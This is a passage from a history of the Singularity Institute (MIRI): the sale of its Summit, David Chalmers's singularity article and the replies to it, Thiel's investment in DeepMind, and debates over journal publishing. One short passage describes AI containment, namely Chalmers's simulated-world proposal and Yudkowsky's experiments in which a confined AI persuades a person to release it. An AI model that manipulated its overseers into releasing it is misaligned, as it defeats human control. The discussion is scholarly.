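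Some of the Institute's reputation for strangeness would have existed without the Summit. Another supporter pointed out in the same discussion that fifteen years earlier most people would have called the idea of Friendly AI crazy, whoever proposed it. But the Summit gave academics a second reason to keep their distance from the Institute.

### A workshop and a sale

The Institute also used the Summit to do research. After the 2011 event in New York, it held a workshop, which Salamon and Muehlhauser wrote up in a working paper the next year. The timing was convenient because some of the specialists the Institute wanted to consult were already in the city for the Summit.

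By then the Summit was becoming less important to the Institute's leaders. Their strategic plan of August 2011 had four priorities, and Muehlhauser later listed the Summit fourth, after research, outreach and better management. In late 2011 Singularity University offered to buy the Summit. The deal took another year to close, and Singularity University (2012) announced it on 6 December 2012.

The buyer wanted a larger Summit organised around the eight subjects it already taught, which included energy, medicine, design, and a single subject covering AI and robotics. The buyer also acquired the Singularity Institute brand and the web address singularity.org. The Institute was to find a new name and, in some later years, help produce the conference.

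Muehlhauser gave two reasons for the sale, in which the Institute gave up its claim to the word "Singularity" after trying for twelve years to make it respectable. The first was the confusion over names. In the announcement, he said that the word's meaning had broadened since 2000, and that a new name would prevent future doubt about which organisation was which.

The second reason was a change of strategy. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser wrote that the Institute had spent those years mainly on "movement-building", through the Summit, LessWrong and other projects. He said it now had enough supporters to find qualified researchers among them, if it could afford their salaries, and summed this up as "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". MIRI gave donors the same explanation in its *2012 winter matching challenge* (2012) and asked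 them for $115,000.

Another reason was that the Institute would have needed new people to run the next Summit, because Vassar had already left and Willey moved to Michigan at the end of 2012.

The announcement did not include a price. The tax returns record $332,324 from sales of assets in 2012 and $365,806 in 2013, after none in the two years before. The summaries do not identify the assets, but the conference and the brand were the most valuable things the Institute is known to have sold. Some of the 2013 figure may have come from selling investments. If both sums came from the deal, the Institute earned nearly $700,000, almost as much as its total programme income over the last three Summit years, and had no venue to pay for.

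Most of the money went into a separate fund for a team of Friendly AI researchers. The Institute had already tried out such a team in November 2012, when Yudkowsky and three mathematically trained colleagues, Marcello Herreshoff, Paul Christiano and Mihály Barasz, spent a week at its Berkeley office working on a single problem. The participants themselves estimated that their result was worth one to three papers if published, and this was the kind of work the Institute now wanted to produce.

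Muehlhauser called the sale "the non-profit equivalent of a successful exit", in which a start-up's founders sell their company at a profit. It was a good business decision, because the Summit had made only a small surplus and the Institute could spend the proceeds on research. According to Timelines Wiki, Joshua Fox, who had spoken for the Institute in Munich, was among those who welcomed the decision. Others feared that Singularity University's broader programme would leave less room for long-term thinking. Muehlhauser was confident that the Summit was "in good hands", but the October 2012 Summit was the last.

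## Two results of the Summits: David Chalmers's paper and an early investor in DeepMind

Two talks at the Summits had lasting consequences. David Chalmers, a philosopher famous for his work on consciousness, spoke in New York in 2009 and then wrote a long journal article on the singularity. Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former games designer from London, spoke in San Francisco in 2010, reportedly because he wanted to meet Peter Thiel. Thiel then invested in Hassabis's new AI company, DeepMind.

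### An old interest and a new invitation

Chalmers (2012), in *The Singularity: A Reply*, recalled that he began thinking about self-improving machines in the early 1990s, long before the Institute existed, when he was a graduate student in Douglas Hofstadter's AI laboratory at Indiana University. In 1996 he argued on Australian television that an intelligence explosion was possible. The next year he found the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website and was fascinated by the thought that all of human history might converge on a single point.

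David Chalmers wrote in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) that the Institute's invitation to speak at the 2009 Summit had "spurred" him to think further. He called his talk there "Simulation and the singularity", and later spoke on the subject in Tucson, Delhi, New York and elsewhere. By the time he lectured at Oxford on 10 May 2010, the talk had the article's title, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Lecture* (2010). The 59-page article came out that year in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Two of the six people he thanked for comments, Carl Shulman and Michael Vassar, worked for the Institute.

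### The argument, premise by premise

I. J. Good had made the central point in a few sentences in 1965. Chalmers wanted to state it so exactly that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step was wrong. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" was a machine as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. In shortened form, he argued:

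1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.
4. So there will be AI++.

Chalmers allowed centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each later step, which made him far more cautious than Kurzweil or the young Yudkowsky. He also said the argument holds only if nothing stops intelligent beings from using their ability to build more intelligent ones. A nuclear war or a ban on the research could stop them.

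Chalmers gave two arguments that there will be AI. The first, based on brain emulation, is that the brain is a machine whose parts obey physical laws, so people will eventually be able to simulate those parts closely, and the simulation will behave as a brain does. Some philosophers object that the simulation would have no real understanding. Chalmers set this aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, because a machine that acts superintelligently will transform the world whether or not it is conscious. The second argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

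The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the AI. Programmers can improve almost any program or learning algorithm, but improving some other methods of creating intelligence does not produce greater intelligence. People already create human-level intelligence by having children, and Chalmers pointed out that better sex does not make the children more intelligent. A more accurate brain emulation would not be more intelligent either, though emulated brains might run faster and help to find a better method.

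Chalmers's argument for the step from AI+ to AI++ relied on what he called the "proportionality thesis", that a gain in intelligence brings at least an equal gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. If each machine designs one 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent.

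Chalmers thought large gains were plausible because small differences in ability can have enormous effects. His example was Alan Turing, whose brain was not very different from an average person's but who helped to invent the computer. The example is suggestive, but one inventor's success shows little about whether machines could keep improving machines for 49 generations.

Other critics doubt that intelligence is one thing that can grow. The philosopher Ned Block suggested that it may be a disparate "bag of tricks", according to the blog post *The Singularity, Again*. Chalmers answered that the argument needs only one ability that improves itself, such as programming, provided that other important abilities improve along with it. He admitted that nobody knew how closely abilities such as programming, scientific research and waging war would be connected in a machine.

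Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was that people, or the machines themselves, would choose to stop. When he discussed this at West Point, the American military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that their government would not prevent such research, because a foreign power might then succeed first.

### What Chalmers took from Yudkowsky

Chalmers's bibliography lists four works by Yudkowsky, as many as by Bostrom and more than by anyone else except Chalmers. Three were web pages, and the fourth was the AI chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

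Chalmers took a short statement of the "speed explosion" from a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky. If computing speed doubles with every two years of work, and AIs do the work, the first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. All the doublings together take four years, after which speed would be infinite if the laws of physics allowed it. Chalmers noted that Yudkowsky had already marked the essay "obsolete". The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had made the same argument in 1985.

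The Institute's work mattered more to the part of the journal article about making the outcome good. In a footnote, Chalmers, a leading philosopher, referred readers to *Creating Friendly AI* for a discussion in "much more depth". Yudkowsky had put that paper online nine years earlier and had since disowned it too.

Chalmers proposed keeping the first AIs in a simulated world, where people could study them before giving the AIs any access to the real one. But he concluded that no such world could be "leakproof", because people have to observe an AI to learn anything from it, and what they observe might persuade them to let it out. As evidence he cited Yudkowsky's experiments, in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to talk another into releasing it. He therefore wanted to keep information about people out of the simulated world, so that the AI would not learn how to influence them.

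Chalmers did not adopt all the Institute's views. He called a provably friendly AI "a sort of ideal" and thought it optimistic to expect the first AI to be one. He would rather have started with emulated or enhanced human brains, whose values would at least be familiar. He leaned towards the view that a highly intelligent machine could have any values, as Fox and Shulman argued in Munich that autumn, but he was less certain than they were.

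### Twenty-six replies

The journal's symposium began at a party after the 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson. Awret (2012) recalled in *Introduction* that he and Chalmers agreed there to collect responses to the article. Awret became guest editor, and the invited and submitted commentaries filled two issues in 2012. Their 28 authors included nine academic philosophers and eight AI researchers.

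Chalmers sorted the 26 articles roughly by their attitude to an intelligence explosion. The last column below shows how many in each group had an author who had spoken at a Summit by 2011, according to the *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*.

| Attitude | Articles | By a Summit speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Firmly in favour | 4 | 3 |
| Sympathetic | 11 | 2 |
| Mildly sceptical | 3 | 1 |
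| Firmly sceptical | 7 | 0 |
| Not classified | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **26** | **6** |

Twenty of the articles came from people who had never spoken at a Summit, including Daniel Dennett, one of the best-known philosophers of the time. Chalmers had brought the subject to people well outside the Institute's circle. The new contributors were also much more critical than the Summit's speakers.

Only three articles were mainly about how to make the outcome good. In one, Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a slightly superhuman machine that would watch over humanity and stop anyone from building a more powerful AI until people understood the risks. Chalmers replied that a nanny would be harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so by the time it was ready, somebody would probably have built a more intelligent machine that the nanny could not control.

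### Was human intelligence a fluke?

Shulman and Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence* examined Chalmers's argument from evolution, which is that intelligence cannot be very hard to produce if a blind process produced it. But people could only have found themselves on a planet where evolution had produced intelligence, however hard that was.

In an invented example, intelligent life evolves either on one suitable planet in ten or on one in a billion. In both cases, everyone who wonders how often it evolves lives on a planet where it did. Human existence therefore does not show which rate is correct. If the rate is one in a billion, the fact that humans evolved gives engineers little reason for confidence.

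The "self-indication assumption", a rule that favours theories on which more observers exist, might rescue the argument. If the two possibilities seem equally likely at first, the rule makes the easy one 100 million times as likely as the hard one, because the easy one implies 100 million times as many inhabited planets. Philosophers disagree about the rule, partly because it would let someone become almost certain that the universe is full of life without making any astronomical observations.

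Animals provide less controversial evidence. In slides on the same argument, Shulman pointed out that octopuses, crows and elephants all descend from an ancestor that resembled a flatworm. They became fairly intelligent separately, so that much intelligence was probably not a fluke. Human intelligence may have been easy to evolve too, but he allowed that the step from a crow's or a chimpanzee's intelligence to a person's may be the hard one, or that the common ancestor's nervous system may have been unusually easy to extend.

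Shulman and Bostrom thought such evidence could at least partly answer the objection. But they estimated that even if evolution did not need much luck, computers would have to improve at their usual rate for more than a century before anyone could simply rerun it.

Chalmers agreed with much of this and decided that the evolutionary argument should be secondary to the one from brain emulation. Through a journal exchange, a researcher from the Institute had helped to change how a leading philosopher weighed his own arguments.

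### McDermott and the superteacher

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, was one of the few firm sceptics who dealt with Chalmers's argument in detail. He objected that a series of ever smaller improvements reaches a limit, as when each gain is half the previous one, and that nobody can extend a method for ever. According to Awret, he also thought that breakthroughs in hardware come in unpredictable jumps, so nobody can count on the next one.

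Chalmers answered that he had defined each machine in the series as better than its maker by at least a fixed amount, so the gains could not shrink to nothing. This is correct, but McDermott could still deny that anyone will build such a series. Chalmers recognised that this was the real question, and he was disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis.

A teacher in his audience at Berkeley challenged the thesis with an analogy. If people trained a "superteacher", who taught better than any existing teacher, the superteacher could train even better ones, since training teachers is itself a kind of teaching, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this. A teacher who is 10 per cent better does not necessarily produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and the pupils' brains have limits. Machines may escape those limits, because engineers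 can redesign them, but that has to be shown separately.

After a misunderstanding with McDermott, the journal's editors printed a faulty draft of his article, and he posted a corrected version on his own web page.

Philosophers still argue about the article. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that the article fails to justify its assumptions about growth. Another recent paper, *rebooting the singularity*, defends a weaker version of the hypothesis that its authors consider nearly as worrying.

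Without the Summit, Chalmers might still have written about the subject eventually, but he had known of it for well over a decade before the invitation led him to do so. His article helped the Institute because in it he told his colleagues that academic resistance to the idea was "a shame" and gave them an argument they could dispute without first reading years of online discussion. The Institute gained a serious hearing, though not agreement, and most of the commentators said little about its main concern, how to make AI safe.

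### Hassabis and Thiel

Hassabis and Shane Legg, a New Zealander he had met at University College London, spoke at the 2010 Summit. Hassabis said that researchers had tried either to write down the rules of thought or to copy the brain's wiring. He compared copying the wiring to examining a computer's transistors to understand Microsoft Excel. He wanted to borrow the brain's general methods instead, such as replaying experiences during sleep to learn from them.

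In *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for the magazine *1843*, Hodson calls the lecture "an alibi". He reports that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation because he wanted one minute with Thiel. At the previous Summit, Thiel had said he was less afraid of a robot uprising than of the Singularity taking too long to arrive.

Hassabis described the conversation to the *New York Times*, and Business Insider repeated his account. He knew that Thiel loved chess, so he talked about the bishop and the knight, which have the same value but different strengths. "I was preparing for that meeting for a year," he said. Thiel agreed to meet him, Legg and their co-founder, Mustafa Suleyman, the next day, and later invested about $2.25 million. Hodson puts Thiel's share at £1.4 million, about the same amount at the exchange rate of the time, out of the £2 million that DeepMind raised.

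The Summit's programme lists the talks, and the matching figures make the size of the investment fairly certain. The account of the conversation depends on Hassabis's memory, and he gave it after he had become famous. Hodson interviewed 25 people, most of them anonymously, but Hassabis refused to speak to him. The year-long search for an invitation therefore has no named witness, although it fits Hassabis's own story of a year's preparation.

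Yudkowsky's part is harder to establish. LittleSis, an online database of powerful people, describes him as the host of the conference where Hassabis met Thiel, but this exaggerates his role, since the Institute ran the Summit and Vassar was the Institute's president. In some retellings, Yudkowsky introduces the founders to Thiel in person. This is possible, because he knew Thiel and appeared on a panel with Legg at the same Summit, but Hodson's account of the approach does not mention him.

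### The prize to Legg

The Institute's Canadian branch had awarded Legg a prize before that Summit, the one Vassar mentioned in his opening post of 2009. The prize was for work on machine superintelligence, and Legg's 2008 doctoral thesis was titled *Machine Superintelligence*, so the report that he won it for his doctoral work is very probably correct.

Vassar's statement is good evidence that Legg received the prize, because Vassar made it soon afterwards and was in a position to know. The prize shows only that the Institute's own branch liked the work. Chalmers gave a more independent opinion in a footnote to his article, where he praised Legg's "nice discussion" of whether intelligence can be measured, the subject of Legg's talk at the 2010 Summit.

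### A company the Institute might not have wanted

DeepMind would probably have existed without the Summit. Hassabis had prepared for years to work on AI, including by taking a doctorate in neuroscience, and the company's logo was already on his opening slide. He officially founded it three months later, on 15 November 2010. But few investors then wanted to fund research on artificial general intelligence, and Thiel provided 70 per cent of the initial funding. Without him, the founders might have started later or with much less money. Jaan Tallinn, the Institute's other wealthy supporter, invested only in later rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent, according to a comment, evidently his own, in *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*.

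It is much less clear that the investment served the Institute's aims. The Institute did not want anyone to build an advanced AI before somebody knew how to make it safe. But its conference had helped DeepMind, which set out to build one, raise money from Thiel, who feared delay. He put about nine times as much into DeepMind as he had given the Institute over roughly the same year. Google bought the company in 2014 for $600 million, and Hodson reports that the early investors made a return of 5,000 per cent. Profits on that scale gave other investors a reason to fund the same kind of research.

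The founders tried to keep control of what they were building. An anonymous source told Hodson that before the sale they signed an agreement with Google that put any future AGI technology under an ethics board. Another source told him that all three founders sat on it. If somebody was going to build such a machine anyway, the Institute had reason to prefer people who thought about its dangers. But an ethics board at one company cannot restrain its competitors. In June 2026 Hassabis was worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading AI laboratories and called for "smart regulation", according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). DeepMind's success had probably helped to start that race, and Shulman, Armstrong and Bostrom had modelled one like it years earlier.

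## The dispute over academic journals and the Springer volume of 2012

Luke Muehlhauser thought talk of the Singularity was silly when he knew only a little of Kurzweil's work. He changed his mind because of arguments by Good, Yudkowsky and Chalmers, and quit his IT job to write about Friendly AI full time. Early in 2011, shortly before he joined the Institute, he publicly criticized the way it published its work. The dispute that followed lasted into 2012, while people at the Institute were preparing its first journal articles and several chapters for a Springer book.

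### Five reasons to publish in journals

In *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals* (2011), a LessWrong post, Muehlhauser pointed out that the Institute had published nothing in an established peer-reviewed journal in ten years of work. He thought this set it apart from almost every other research institute of its age. He estimated that he had read about 80 per cent of the literature on machine ethics, and he believed that on the most important issues the field had not caught up with what Yudkowsky thought in 2001. He partly blamed the Institute, which had not presented its ideas in the language and the journals that these researchers used.

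He gave five reasons for changing this:

1. Many donors know the difference between a conference paper and a journal article, and would find the Institute more credible if it had articles.
2. Its views would look more academic and "less cult-like".
3. Short articles with proper references could answer common questions, such as why programmers can't just tell an AI to maximise human happiness. Without them, the Institute had to send people to dozens of interlinked blog posts.
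4. Some very clever people might start to work on the problem.
5. Critics would respond, and some of their criticism would be useful.

Muehlhauser added the fifth reason only after a reader suggested it. The reader thought it should be the main purpose of any publication. It is the only one of the five that allows for the Institute being wrong, since the other four concern spreading or building on ideas assumed to be right.

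Another reader doubted that journals were necessary for the fourth purpose, since *Time* magazine had mentioned the Institute's plan to build a Friendly AI and any curious specialist in machine ethics could look it up. Muehlhauser replied that academics always have more to read than they have time for, and that many use peer review to decide what to skip. A philosopher who opened *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV) would recognise a familiar kind of theory, notice that Yudkowsky did not answer the familiar objections to it, and probably stop reading.

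### Fred's diamond in philosophers' language

Most of the post was practical advice. Muehlhauser had never published in a philosophy journal, so he relayed what published authors had told him or written online. He wrote that the easiest way to get published was to be a respected professor, and the next easiest was to co-author with one. Anyone else had to read hundreds of articles to absorb the style, relate each argument to earlier work, send a late draft to the philosophers it discussed, and start with less prestigious journals.

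As an example, Muehlhauser imagined that it was still 2004 and that he and Yudkowsky were rewriting CEV for a journal. They would begin with the existing work on giving machines ethical goals, at that time about two dozen publications under names such as "artificial morality" and "computational ethics". Next, they would replace much of Yudkowsky's vocabulary. The table applies Muehlhauser's changes to the story of Fred, who asks for box A because he wrongly believes it contains a diamond.

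| In CEV | In a journal article |
|---|---|
| Fred's "volition" is for box B | Fred wants the diamond as an end and box A only as a means to it. If he were fully informed, he would choose box B |
| "Extrapolating" Fred's choice of box | Correcting his mistake about the means, while the end stays the same |
| "Extrapolating" what people would wish if they "had grown up farther together" | Changing the ends themselves |
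| "Spread" | Uncertainty |
| "Muddle" | Inconsistency or incoherence |

Replacing "spread" and "muddle" only saves readers from learning new words. The two uses of "extrapolating" matter more, because Yudkowsky used the same word for two different operations.

Suppose somebody tells Fred that the diamond is in box B. He changes boxes but wants the diamond as much as before, and its location determines which choice is right. But suppose Fred would lose all interest in diamonds after ten years in a monastery, and would want a whole collection after ten years in the jewellery trade. No fact about the boxes can determine which of these later Freds should represent the present one. Somebody has to choose the process that Fred goes through, and this choice largely determines the answer.

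The story of the boxes therefore supports less of CEV than it appears to. Hardly anyone would object to a machine that gives Fred the box with the diamond in it, but a machine that gives him what he would want after years of growth he has not had needs a separate defence. Yudkowsky had already admitted that the choice of method was not neutral, but Muehlhauser's restatement makes the difficulty much easier to locate. The boundary between the two cases is not perfectly sharp, because a new fact sometimes changes people's ends too. Somebody who learns how a farm treats its animals, for example, may start to care about animals.

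The restatement also connects CEV to objections that philosophers had already raised. Muehlhauser mentioned a major paper by David Sobel on what people would want if they were fully informed. Sobel doubted that anyone could ever compare all the lives open to them, because living one kind of life can make a person unable to appreciate another. An AI that tried to predict the informed wishes of everyone alive would face this problem for each person.

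Muehlhauser did not know whether CEV could overcome such objections. He thought it more ambitious than any other theory of its type, and probably more problematic as a result. He had tried to read the paper a few times but got too confused to keep going until he fully understood it, even though few people were better prepared to read it or more eager to agree with it. According to him, Yudkowsky accepted that the distinction between means and ends was useful, but had left it out because the paper was not detailed enough for it to matter.

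### Yudkowsky's audience

In the comments, Yudkowsky challenged the post, suggesting that if the Institute published its ideas in a philosophy journal so that academics could discuss them "without losing face", it would then have to write a separate essay for anyone who actually wanted to understand them. He had opened Sobel's paper hoping to find details he could use for CEV, but gave up after a couple of pages. He did not want Friendly AI to become a field where people win prestige by writing papers that are hard to read.

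He added that philosophers were "not the actual audience". He thought the people who mattered were the general public and competent AGI researchers, and that a philosophy journal was at best a roundabout way to reach them. He would also dismiss any moral theory that did not treat value as part of the natural world, because nobody could turn such a theory into a program.

Muehlhauser agreed that Sobel's paper was a poor model, but pointed out that Bostrom wrote clearly and still got into journals. He found most published philosophy easier to follow than CEV, and Yudkowsky conceded that CEV needed rewriting. Muehlhauser also argued that the AGI researchers Yudkowsky wanted to reach read *IEEE Intelligent Systems* and *Minds and Machines*, which expected the same style.

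Yudkowsky was right that journal articles are a bad way to address the public. But the public cannot easily judge an argument about the goals of machines, so it tends to rely on experts, who rely on reviewed work. Muehlhauser was too confident about what AI researchers read. *Minds and Machines* is mainly a philosophy journal, and the machine learning researchers whose methods led to today's most capable systems published mostly at conferences.

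He did not much admire philosophy himself. In his LessWrong post "Philosophy: A Diseased Discipline", he called Chalmers's article the best single summary of the argument for an intelligence explosion, but thought it made less progress than Yudkowsky's 2008 blog debate with Robin Hanson. He wanted the Institute to write for journals mainly to reach the people who read them.

One reader checked fifteen journals that Muehlhauser had recommended and found only two that seemed to be free to read. Muehlhauser's solution was to put copies of the papers on the Institute's website, if the journals allowed it.

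The biggest obstacle was a lack of people to write such papers. Yudkowsky said that only he and Shulman at the Institute could write them, and he was busy with a book. He thought a professor might be able to supervise a visiting fellow who did the writing, but hiring one would not be easy. When one reader asked who would read the literature for the researchers, another suggested Muehlhauser.

### Four reasons against

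On 10 April 2011 Muehlhauser posted *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*, a list of arguments he said he had recently learned about. Articles on websites seemed to get more attention, and do more good, than the versions in journals. Journal articles took a lot of time, money and expertise, and had to get past biased reviewers and editors who disliked new ideas. Finally, the Institute could work with established academics, as Shulman was doing, and influence what they wrote.

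Readers wanted to know more, but Muehlhauser did not plan to elaborate. Several found the list weak. One saw no conflict between websites and journals, since Bostrom put his drafts online and then published them. A mathematician reported that people in his field were slightly more likely to look at an online draft if a major journal had accepted it. Others asked how much extra work it took to get a good paper into a journal once it was written. Muehlhauser admitted that other people had usually thanked Shulman in their papers' acknowledgements rather than naming him as an author, so this route gave the Institute influence but little visible credit.

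A commenter who valued peer review said that journals often return a fairly good paper with a detailed list of criticisms, and that the paper is usually very good by the time the author has addressed them all. The Institute's self-published papers had never gone through this process.

Somebody in the discussion had quoted a speaker at a sceptics' conference who would treat any unreviewed work like the ramblings of a crank. The obvious counterexample was Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, and simply posted his proof on arXiv in 2002 and 2003. His example does little to support the Institute's case, because he was already a respected mathematician and other specialists could check his proof line by line, which nobody could do with a forecast about superintelligence. They published their checks before a foundation offered him its prize.

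### "Essentially no academics"

In November 2011 Muehlhauser, by then executive director, invited questions on LessWrong. One reader told him that "essentially no academics" believed the Institute did high-quality research. The reader thought most of its publications, including *Timeless Decision Theory*, were high-level arguments that would not impress people working in AI and machine learning.

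A colleague of Muehlhauser's, almost certainly Shulman, answered with a list of exceptions. Chalmers considered the Institute's work on decision theory a major advance, though he was frustrated that the Institute had not done more to tell philosophers about it. Bostrom, Omohundro and the economist James Miller had all said that the Institute's work helped their own. The colleague also clarified that Evan Williams, by then a philosopher at Purdue University, rather than Andrew Sepielli, had written the Rutgers dissertation that named *Creating Friendly AI* as one of its three inspirations.

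Shulman, if it was him, granted that these people were a minority and that the Institute had no staff with doctorates. His list does show that "no" was wrong, but it is short, and several of the people on it had close ties to the Institute. Chalmers's opinion is also second-hand. The dissertation is better evidence because its acknowledgement is in writing and a leading department examined the work.

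The reply gave another reason for the thin record, one that had played little part in the argument that spring. Yudkowsky was reluctant to release work that he thought could help someone build an AGI. This is sensible for a group that believes its best results are dangerous. But outsiders cannot distinguish secret research from no research, so the policy made it even more important for the Institute's published work to be convincing.

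### The chapter by Muehlhauser and Salamon

The Institute's most ambitious attempt to convince academics appeared in *Singularity Hypotheses*, an edited volume from Springer, rather than in a journal. The lead editor was Amnon Eden, the computer scientist who had run the sessions on the singularity in Barcelona and Munich. His co-editors were the philosophers James Moor, Johnny Søraker and Eric Steinhart. The book has a 2012 copyright date but came out the following spring, which may be why MIRI's list has no book chapters for 2012.

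Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wrote the opening chapter of its first part, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import". Muehlhauser described it as the first text, apart from Chalmers's article, to summarise many of the Institute's main arguments with the clarity of academic writing. In it, he and Salamon defended three claims:

1. There is a substantial chance that people will create human-level AI before 2100.
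2. If they do, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion.
3. An uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, but a controlled one would benefit them enormously.

They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many different environments, taking account of the resources used, to avoid the question of whether a machine can really think. In support of the first claim, they argued that experts have a bad record of predicting AI, so a sensible person should spread their expectations over many decades. They listed developments that might delay human-level AI, such as an end to the improvement of computer chips or a collapse of civilisation, and others that might bring it sooner, such as better algorithms, larger collections of data and the profits companies could expect. They concluded that someone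 this uncertain has no good grounds for ruling out human-level AI within the century.

The second claim depends on advantages that a machine would have over a brain of equal ability. Signals travel along human nerve fibres at no more than about 75 metres a second, roughly a four-millionth of the speed of light. A brain has to fit inside a skull, while a computer can fill a warehouse. Training a human scientist takes decades, but anyone with enough hardware could copy a trained AI as often as they liked, and the copies would all have the same goals. The AI could also edit its own program. Muehlhauser and Salamon expected it to do so because, as Omohundro had argued, greater intelligence helps with almost any goal.

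The third claim combines this power with Yudkowsky's argument that human values are complex and that an AI with slightly wrong goals might therefore leave out something essential. Muehlhauser and Salamon recommended that researchers try to advance AI safety faster than AI's general abilities.

The claims are modest, but together they justify a research programme. For example, a reader might think there is a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2100, a 50 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would follow, and a 20 per cent chance that the explosion would end in disaster. The overall risk would then be 5 per cent (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2). A more sceptical reader who halves all three figures still gets about 0.6 per cent, a frightening risk when the loss would be everything people value.

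This was close to what Goertzel had asked for in 2010, when he complained that nobody had set out the Institute's argument in one place. But he had wanted a case that an unproven AGI would very probably end the human race, and the chapter makes a weaker claim that is much easier to defend. The second step of the chapter's argument also has the weakness McDermott found in Chalmers's. The advantages of machines show that an AI could become superhuman, but not that each improvement would make the next one easy enough to keep the process going.

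In 2012, another critic, a LessWrong reader, found the Institute's papers "fluffy" because they defended points that seemed obvious to him, such as the arrival of human-level AI before 2100. He considered them closer to outreach than to research, but meant this partly as praise, because he thought people with publications get invited to give interviews and sit on panels. The description fits this chapter, which contains little that would have been new to regular LessWrong readers. Its contribution was to present the argument in about thirty pages, with references, for people who did not read the site.

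### Replies in the same book

The editors followed most chapters with a short response by another author. Hanson, replying to Muehlhauser and Salamon, argued that AI would be a new case of an old conflict between generations, and that their worry has little to do with whether humanity's successors are artificial or how intelligent they are. In his account, change has accelerated over human history, and values change faster when abilities do. People therefore see more of both kinds of change within one lifetime, and older generations increasingly have to live alongside younger ones that are more powerful and do not share their values.

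Hanson's point is useful because answering it requires people who worry about AI to say how much change in values they would accept. People in 1700 would have disliked much about the present, but few people today would want them to have prevented it. An AI, however, might have neither a human brain nor a human upbringing, and so might differ from its makers far more than any generation has differed from the last. Hanson could reply that this is a difference of degree, but a large enough difference might leave a world without any people in it, rather than one that people would find strange.

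Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, also on the staff, contributed "The Singularity and Machine Ethics". It provided the short, referenced answer that Muehlhauser had wanted in 2011 for people who asked why an AI could not simply maximise happiness. The paper describes a "Golem Genie", a machine with enormous power that follows instructions to the letter and is about to carry out whatever moral theory its listener chooses. If the theory is that pleasure is good, the genie might fill the universe with tiny minds that feel pleasure and do nothing else. If the theory is that suffering is bad, it might painlessly kill everything that can suffer. Such examples show that a rule which sounds reasonable from a person can be disastrous when a powerful machine takes it literally, though they do not refute every moral theory.

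They then surveyed psychology and neuroscience for evidence that people do not know exactly what they want, and ended by recommending "ideal preference" theories, the philosophers' term for ideas such as CEV. The translation that Muehlhauser had sketched on LessWrong was now in print. The philosopher Jordi Vallverdú wrote the response.

Yudkowsky contributed the abridged version of his Oxford chapter, and Colin Allen, who had co-written a well-known book on machine ethics, replied to it in print. Muehlhauser's post had listed Allen among the leading researchers in the field, and Muehlhauser had worried that such people might never have heard of Yudkowsky.

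A whole part of the book was devoted to scepticism, so it did not simply present the Institute's views. Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello compared belief in the Singularity with belief in miracles and concluded that it rests on faith rather than evidence or proof, though they did not claim that the Singularity would never happen. The sceptics at the Summits had mostly questioned how fast technology would advance, whereas these three criticised the believers' reasoning. Michael Anissimov, the Institute's media director, wrote one of the two responses, and scholars could cite both sides.

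Muehlhauser later said that he received a batch of review comments on his two chapters, used the helpful ones and ignored the rest, and thought both chapters had improved significantly. His account supports what he had hoped for from peer review. It also suggests that the editors were easy to satisfy, because a strict journal seldom lets an author ignore comments he finds useless.

### Two papers on digital minds

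Kaj Sotala's two articles for the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*, the Institute's first in a journal, appeared in June 2012. Muehlhauser had listed the journal among places that published work on AGI, so the Institute had done roughly what he advised. But the articles appeared in a special issue on copying minds into computers, and one of its guest editors was Ben Goertzel, who had selected Yudkowsky's first book chapter a decade earlier.

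In "Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds", Sotala examined in detail what Muehlhauser and Salamon had covered in a few pages. He grouped the advantages of a digital mind under hardware, self-improvement and cooperation, and added a list of human handicaps, such as biased reasoning. He concluded that the speed at which such a mind could exploit its advantages depends heavily on how fast hardware improves and how easy minds are to modify. The survey is careful but does not show that anyone will build a digital mind.

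Sotala wrote "Coalescing Minds" with Harri Valpola, a Finnish neural network researcher. They described how people might join two or more brains with artificial connections. The effect could range from better communication to a merger into one mind, like a split-brain operation in reverse. They also suggested that someone's personality might move gradually from an ageing brain into an artificial extension of it. The paper has little to do with making AI safe, and a machine learning researcher would probably have found it stranger than anything in Yudkowsky's Oxford chapters.

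A reader who commented on the Institute's publishing around this time thought that it had set itself too low a bar and that many papers with little impact would not help. He would first have sent the boldest ideas to a famous journal that sometimes prints odd papers, such as the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. He would also have published modest results that nobody could dispute in specialist journals, to show that he was sane. His plan was sound, but it required the Institute to have such results.

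### Whether papers are worth writing

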